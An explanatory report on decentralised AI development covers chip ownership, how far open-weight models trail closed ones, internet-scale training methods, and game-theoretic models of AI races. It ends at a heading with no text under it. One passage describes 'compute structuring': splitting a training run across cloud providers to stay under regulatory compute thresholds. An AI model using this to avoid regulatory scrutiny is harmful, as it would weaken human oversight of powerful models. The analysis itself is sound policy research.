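# Decentralised AI and the incentives of many independent developers

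## What makes it hard to steer many independent AI developers?

In decentralised AI development, many parties build, modify and release AI models, each deciding for itself. An independent developer is any company, state body, research group or volunteer network that can decide on its own to train, modify or release a model. The number of developers matters because part of the harm from a careless release falls on people who had no say in it, including other developers. Game theory and complexity theory are both relevant to this problem. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Complexity theory refers to two separate fields, the study of systems with many interacting parts and the study of how much work it takes to compute an answer.

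### Training, weights and compute

Nearly all the models in question are neural networks, which are webs of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. The model predicts something, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which over 100 experts assess the technology for governments, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Fine-tuning, a stage that needs less computation, adapts a trained model to a particular use and can also remove behaviours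 that the original developer put in.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model to compute an output from an input, which is called inference. Deployment means making the model available for real use. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish it, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

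Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

### Four things that can be spread out

People who call AI decentralised may mean that many parties own the chips, that many take part in training, that many hold the weights, or that many run models for users. A system can be decentralised in one of these ways but not in others. One company trained DeepSeek R1 and then released the weights to everyone. *Agora* (2026), by contrast, describes a system for training a language model over the internet on graphics chips that anyone may contribute. Each machine handles only part of the model, so no single party ever has the complete weights.

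Chips are harder to spread unnoticed than data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that those other inputs are easy to share, and that the first holder loses nothing by sharing them. A chip sits in one place, draws power, and comes from a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps. Governments can therefore detect and count large stocks of compute, and deny access to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips, and can verify that the chips are busy with other work, they can be confident that no dangerous project is under way in secret. Each additional chip owner is another party that governments have to find and inspect, and could supply a developer whom other owners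 have refused.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run across several sites. In distributed training, one party stays in charge, as when a company uses several of its own data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, and the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place pushes companies towards it. In decentralised training, the machines belong to different parties and connect over the internet. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a language model from the startup Prime Intellect. The stated goal is a run with no coordinator at all, which nobody had fully reached by mid-2025. In both kinds, copies of the model train separately on different data and from time to time pool what they have learned. Both rely on newer algorithms that let the copies synchronise far less intensively, often by a factor of up to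 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

Deployment can also be dispersed. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks such as Petals and Bittensor that split a single request between machines in different places, whose owners need not trust one another. But Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips, typically in large clusters that most actors cannot afford. Large-scale use can therefore stay concentrated among a few actors even when the weights are widely available.

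### What a government can do when developers are few

A government dealing with only a handful of developers can identify them, bargain with them, cut one off from something it needs, and order the recall of a model. The United States used several of these powers within three weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The government used export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and officials told the company they were worried about a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic restored access after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s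 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The recall removed the models the same night, after a single letter to one company. It is less clear whether this made anyone safer. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, replied that the technique found only minor flaws and that other public models could find the same flaws without it. If that is right, withdrawing one developer's model achieves little while a rival offers the same ability. This problem grows with the number of developers, even if every one of them is known and obeys orders.

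Governments have much less control over open-weight models than over closed ones. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps a working copy and can post it elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The host of a closed model can also push a fix to every user at once, whereas the publisher of open weights can only offer one, which users may not install. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible and adds that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. There are good reasons to publish weights, including giving access to researchers and to groups that could never pay for a training run, but doing so makes recall impossible.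 It also makes it harder to bargain with developers, because the original developer's promises do not bind those who modify its model, and harder to keep newcomers out, because anyone with a copy can skip the most expensive part of the work.

Keeping weights private slows the spread of capabilities but doesn't stop it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, without needing the teacher's weights. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

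Dispersed training mainly makes it harder to identify the models that deserve scrutiny. Several regulatory frameworks pick them out with a FLOP threshold, so a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny can split a run into smaller jobs and place them with different cloud providers, a practice that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Detecting it requires noticing that the jobs communicate with each other, which they may do only rarely. The machines training INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes, and the interval could have been longer. If a run ever works without a coordinator, there will be nobody to bargain with, and seizing one machine will not stop the run because the others can reorganise and continue. Dispersed deployment creates a similar problem after training because no single operator can watch for misuse or turn the service off.

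### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The loss of these powers would matter less if every developer had enough reason to be careful anyway. Developers do have some reason, because customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures are weaker for AI than for older industries, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is and partly because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who makes it. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm they do not pay for, and competition makes this worse if time spent on testing lets a rival get ahead. However, late entrants sometimes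 do better than pioneers, and developers have little reason to rush where being first brings little advantage.

In game theory the parties who choose are players, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, everything counted. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. It can still be bad for all of them. Take two developers, each of which can be careful or hasty, with these illustrative payoffs:

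| A developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 6 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | Careful | 6 | 5 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by hurrying, whether its rival is careful (6 instead of 5) or hasty (2 instead of 0). Both developers therefore hurry and get 2 each, though they would get 5 each if both were careful. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium.

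The assurance game, or stag hunt, swaps two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so a developer now does best to be careful if its rival is careful. Mutual caution and mutual haste are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust. A developer who thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 6*p* from caution and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from haste, so caution has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above two-thirds. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer certain of its rival's caution would still hurry.

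Askell and colleagues point out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse does not hold, so it is worth finding out which game developers are in before deciding how much to change their incentives. Such changes can increase the benefit of mutual caution, reduce the loss to a developer who is cautious alone, reduce the gain to one who is hasty alone, or make mutual haste worse for the developers. An incentive scheme makes these changes deliberately, through rules that attach rewards or penalties to actions so that self-interested players choose what the designer wants. Economists call devising such schemes mechanism design.

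### The same haste among two developers and among ten

A very small model can show the effect of the number of developers, without the leads, speeds and secrecy that formal models of AI races add. Suppose hurrying gains a developer 3 but makes every developer, itself included, lose 1. The loss might come from an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. A careful developer gains nothing and still loses 1 for each hasty competitor. Whatever the others do, switching from caution to haste raises a developer's own payoff by 3 − 1 = 2. Everyone therefore hurries, and with *n* developers each ends up with 3 − *n*.

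| Number of developers | Own net gain from haste | Cost of one developer's haste to the others | Payoff to each if all are hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | −7 |

If two developers both hurry, each does better than the 0 they would get if both were careful. Three developers break even. With four or more, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When ten developers all hurry, each gets −7, and one who switches to caution alone drops to −9. The gain from hurrying is 2 in every row, and only the externality grows as developers are added.

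A charge of more than 2 on each hasty act would make caution the better choice for each developer, whether there are ten or a thousand. At 2.5, for example, haste leaves a developer 0.5 worse off than caution, so all ten are careful, each gets 0, and nobody pays the charge. With only two developers, the charge would be a mistake if their haste hurts nobody else, because it would stop something that leaves both better off. The charge also works only if somebody notices the hasty act and knows who committed it. If the collector catches one case in four, the charge has to be above 8 to deter a developer who weighs the odds, and no charge would deter a developer whom nobody can identify.

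The example assumes that harms add up, so that the tenth hasty act hurts as much as the first, but some disasters happen only once. Suppose everyone loses 5 in total, whether one developer hurries or all ten do. A developer who hurries alone gets 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 for caution, so caution is best while all the others are careful. Once another developer has hurried, the 5 is lost anyway, so haste yields −2 and caution yields −5. This is an assurance game, in which a developer will hold back without any charge if it can count on all the others to do the same.

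## How widely are computing power, training and models spread?

The number of other developers a cautious one has to worry about depends on what they are trying to do. Only a few companies can assemble the chips needed to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time. Once a model's weights are public, a very large number of others can run or modify it, because that takes far fewer chips.

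### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch measures each in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, based on its top speed at low-precision arithmetic. The estimates are rough because a chip's real speed depends on the job and the data leave out some owners, but ownership seems to be getting more concentrated.

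The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their frontier AI labs get only part of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for five leading developers:

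| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had 12 to 16 million in operation at that time, depending on how long newly sold chips take to install. The five developers' share is therefore between 38% and 51%, and Epoch guesses it was under half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as the recommendation systems behind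 social media feeds.

A lot of compute lies outside the frontier labs, but much of it belongs to the same five owners. A new developer that needs a large cluster will often have to rent it from a competitor or from a company that supplies its competitors. Even leading developers rent from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A government that wanted to cut a developer off from compute would naturally start with these few owners.

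The use of computing power may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In a deliberately naive calculation by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount each year while the total triples, so they use about 80% of it within five years. Epoch doesn't predict this. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies' growth may slow once they are using most of the computing power that others leave unused.

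### How far open weights trail closed ones

The spread of open weights matters more if the published models are good. Epoch AI scores each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an aggregate measure of general capability, and checks how long ago the best closed model had the same score. In October 2025 it put the average gap at three months, or 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed by four months on average, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

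The gap looks longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A September test of visual reasoning, which asked models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, showed a gap of about seven months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months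 earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

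Part of the disagreement between these numbers is therefore real. Open models seem to be closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones, and a general index averages over skills in which the gap differs. But some of it comes from how people measure:

- **The scores are noisy.** Epoch's central estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, is 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten that in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. However, the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the top of that range it would match GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.
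- **A release can have two dates.** When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from the announcement makes the gap two weeks shorter.
- **Months are not a measure of ability.** If closed models suddenly improve, an open model can be four months behind and still much weaker. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

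It is hard to tell whether the gap between open and closed models is still narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch later put the gap at six to seven months, which might mean that it has started to widen again, or only that Epoch uses different tests.

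Anyone who can pay for the chips to run open models gets something close to frontier ability within about half a year, and running one can be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model also got less far. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

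### How to train one model over the internet

The main obstacle to decentralised training is the speed of ordinary internet connections.

In standard training, each machine holds a copy of the model, works through its own batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to change it to reduce the error. The machines average their gradients, make the same update and start the next batch. Because the gradient is as large as the model, exchanging it takes very fast cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second, about the upload speed of a typical home connection, one update of a model with 671 billion weights would take about 8 days. A full training run needs about 235,000 updates, which would take about 5,000 years.

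**Local steps.** The machines can exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. The 500-fold saving mentioned earlier comes from taking up to 500 local steps between exchanges, at a small loss in quality. But the copies of the model diverge while the machines train alone, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from this, Epoch estimates that 10,000 machines would need six times the compute of a centralised run for the same result. Newer methods try to reduce this loss. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine sends fewer numbers to more of the others, which limits the loss of quality as more machines join.

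**Compressed updates.** A machine can also send less at each exchange by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes. It records what it left out and adds that to the next update, so small changes get through eventually. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *Covenant-72B* to train a model with 72 billion weights. Their machines took 30 local steps between exchanges. Out of every 4,096 changes, each machine then sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change at full precision, or about 146 times fewer. Together with the local steps, this reduces the traffic by a factor of roughly 4,400.

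**Splitting the model.** Both methods require each participant to hold a full copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, far more than a hobbyist has at home. Developers can instead cut the model into groups of layers and give each machine one group. Each machine passes its result to a machine that holds the next group, and the corrections travel back along the same route. *Agora*, the system in which no party holds the complete weights, divides its model into seven such stages and compresses the data sent between them about a hundredfold. Splitting becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data machines must send but quadruples the calculation, so they spend relatively less time waiting for the network.

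Agora's public run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, over 40 days in 2026. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training still reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised setup.

Both runs relied on central components, so a government that objected to either would still have had someone to contact. A single gatekeeping program admits machines to Agora, and Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, hosts the services that monitor the run and save its progress. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to use, as part of a scheme that also rewarded contributors. Participants exchanged their updates through one company's cloud storage.

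The later stages of training are easier to spread. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Much of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately with slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to produce INTELLECT-2 from an existing open-weight model. It isn't clear that this training improved the model. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the original, although the cause may be unrelated to decentralisation.

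### How large the decentralised runs are

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier training. The largest decentralised runs still used only about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years.

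Epoch thinks decentralised training techniques could work at frontier scale but doubts that the networks can gather enough chips. The largest active network it found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest shared computing effort so far. At its peak speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took in 2023. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That would pay for an AI data centre that could train a model at today's frontier, but people bought the equipment because mining pays. From these cases, Epoch concluded that the networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold and that decentralised training was unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

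As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, it reads. By this estimate, the newer Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run to date, but it was already under way when Epoch wrote and falls within the range Epoch gave for the largest runs.

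0G Labs (2026) disputes the record and says that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The number of weights alone doesn't settle the dispute, because a run's size depends just as much on how many tokens the model reads. Later runs were smaller. Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), mentions a run with 8 billion weights on gaming chips that cost $6,500. Neither run suggests that the twentyfold yearly growth continued through 2026.

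Covenant-72B is comparable in quality to centralised models from about three years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023 after training it on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how decentralisation itself affects performance.

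Outsiders can train large models on donated chips as well as by pooling chips over the internet. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena announced a run using chips donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token and is to be trained on 18 trillion tokens. That requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. So far, a single rich donor has made a larger run possible than many small contributors have.

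### What this means for rules triggered by training compute

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and places extra duties on their providers. There seems to be no current count of developers with models above the threshold. A list that Epoch AI compiled in about mid-2025 has 33 such models from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, the French company Mistral, China's Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold. Its later data add at least one more developer, Alibaba, based on a speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max. This is more developers than most discussions of the frontier have in mind, but still few enough for a regulator to talk to all of them.

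The threshold is less useful for finding the most capable models. The table combines Epoch's estimates with the rule-of-thumb figures above:

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Decentralised | 6 × 10²² | about 98 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Decentralised | 4.8 × 10²³ | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Open weights | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Open weights | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
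| *EU threshold* | | *10²⁵* | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold but scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, which is above it. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which took perhaps 86 times as much compute. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but even an error of several times would not change the conclusion. Because developers now get more capability from each FLOP, a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer remarkable and excludes some of the strongest downloadable ones.

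The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow quickly as compute gets cheaper and budgets rise. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 (61 to 528 across its scenarios). Epoch concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would keep the number manageable but exempt even more of the capable open-weight models.

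The list can grow without an increase in the number of models near the frontier. Epoch also projected how many new models a year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. For 2030, its middle scenario has 11 such models, while its pessimistic scenario for AI investment has 3 and its optimistic one has 56. One company can train several of these models.

Decentralised training is still well below the EU's compute threshold. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach it. A year of growth at the earlier rate would close that gap, but the runs of 2026 give little reason to expect such growth. If decentralised runs become large, rules that rely on spotting big training sites may miss them.

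In late 2026, near-frontier models are widely available and decentralised training works at a small scale. Decentralised training at the frontier is still a forecast, and chip ownership has been growing more concentrated. In the games above, perhaps a dozen players can push the frontier forward, but there is no useful upper limit on how many can modify and release a model from a few months behind it.

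## Does an AI race grow more dangerous as developers are added?

The ten hasty developers in the earlier example could only hurry or not hurry, and they had nothing to win. In a real race, a developer chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. In most of the models that economists and philosophers have made of this choice, danger rises as developers are added, but in one it falls. Firms that compete for customers instead of a single prize may also spend more on safety because of their rivals.

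### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's AI is used.

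A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. That sounds odd, but the authors thought it close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

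- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- The risk of disaster rises by *ε*, but only if this team wins, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the two amounts are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). An extra rival doesn't change the gain from cutting a corner, but it reduces the loss because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take no risk, three accept a 33% chance of disaster, five accept 60% and ten accept 80%.

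Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own skill, *x*, weak teams take risks with safety and strong ones don't need to. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, *Δ*, over the runner-up. It has to reduce its safety precautions only until the runner-up would no longer gain by reducing its own further.

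| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if *μ* is small | Risk of disaster if *μ* is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | 0, from *μ* = *en* |
| Their own skill | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), from *μ* = *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's skill | *Δ*/*e*, for the leader | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), from *μ* = *e* |

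A large *μ* means that skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. The formulas give these risks for an enmity of 0.5:

| Importance of skill (*μ*) | What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Their own skill | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| 8 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | Their own skill | 1.2% | 0.1% |
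| 8 | Everyone's skill | 6% | 14% |

Risk is lowest throughout when teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, which surprised the researchers. Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table but two. In one of those, no team takes any risk. In the other, skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. A team then cuts corners if its skill is below 1.5 in a field of two, or below 3 in a field of five. But the winner cuts corners only if every team's skill is below the threshold. The chance of that is 3.5% with two teams and 0.7% with five.

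Public rankings now show roughly how capable each developer's released models are, but they don't cover unreleased models. This seems closest to the case where every team's skill is known, in which extra teams always add risk. How much risk they add depends on *μ*, which nobody knows how to measure.

### One pool of resources or a new one for every lab

The teams in that model can be careless without using any resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but delays its arrival.

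If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its own on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Firms favour speed because they are trying to outpace one another, and probably also because safety spending looks less attractive to a firm when the prize that spending protects will most likely go to someone else.

The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, above which each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 60 to the winner if it goes well, takes 10 from every firm if it goes badly, and is equally likely to do either. Each of *n* equal firms then expects 30/*n* − 5, which is 10 with two firms, zero with six and −2 with ten. If one of the ten drops out, the other nine carry on. The firm that left still faces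 the danger but has no chance of the prize, so it expects −5 and would do better to stay in. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, reports that Dziuda explains the result this way. Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

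Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Above the critical number of firms, it also makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives, but below that number it makes one less likely. Dziuda's explanation is that firms in a small field can use the extra resources to work on safety as well as capability. Limiting everyone's compute could therefore raise this risk when there are only a few developers. But extra resources are not clearly good even in a small field, because AGI's earlier arrival leaves everybody else less time to prepare.

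New developers do not always split an existing pool, since many bring their own money and chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this case. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month has a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by enough. For *n* labs, Gan calculates this hurdle as

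*nr* + *k*(*n* − 1)*w*

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which labs discount later income, *k* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and *w* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with *n* because each lab counts only 1/*n* of the hazard its speed adds. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

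| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The outcome is the same with five labs as with four, because safety work always gets 5% of compute and no lab can put more than the remaining 95% into research. If the labs set one common pace for their joint benefit, their hurdle would be only 0.25%, and they would take 69 months and accept a 6% risk.

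These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The row for three labs is an assumption. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets *k* so that three labs use half their compute for research. Only the other rows follow from the model. The table also assumes that, at a given speed, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each new lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, the hurdle barely changes, at 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Adding a fourth or fifth lab then gives no lab a reason to speed up. The total risk still rises, at least up to five labs, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

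Gan finds that the number of labs would stop mattering if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, because each lab's research would move all of them forward together. Each lab would then choose the common pace without any rule requiring it. Today's open-weight releases fall well short of this. The best trail closed models by months, and companies keep much of their research private, so a head start is still worth having.

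### Why two developers could be worse than ten

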